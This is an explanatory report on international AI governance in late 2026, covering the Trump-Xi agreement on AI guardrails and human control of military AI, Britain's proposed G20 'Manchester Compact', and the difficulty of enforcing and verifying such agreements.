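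Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance also reported that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person made a decision or merely confirmed a machine's.

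Britain has proposed the broadest agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
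- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A developer might therefore meet the first standards with an unsafe model.

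The announcement includes no compute limit, right of inspection or penalty. Independent checks come closest to enforcement, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts, whether a developer could refuse them, or what would happen if it did. The G20 has no permanent staff or legal power to fill these gaps. Each member would have to pass its own law, and Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is not a member. Britain plans to seek the international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if Britain fears losing companies to other countries, but it leaves the government without a working system to offer as a model.

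The plan also depends on the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. If something goes badly wrong, their leaders may want more than incident channels. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could make real international rules possible, and recommends that governments draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks beforehand. Diplomats could then adopt a treaty within weeks, but it would take years to develop reliable on-chip meters and install them in enough chips. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies.
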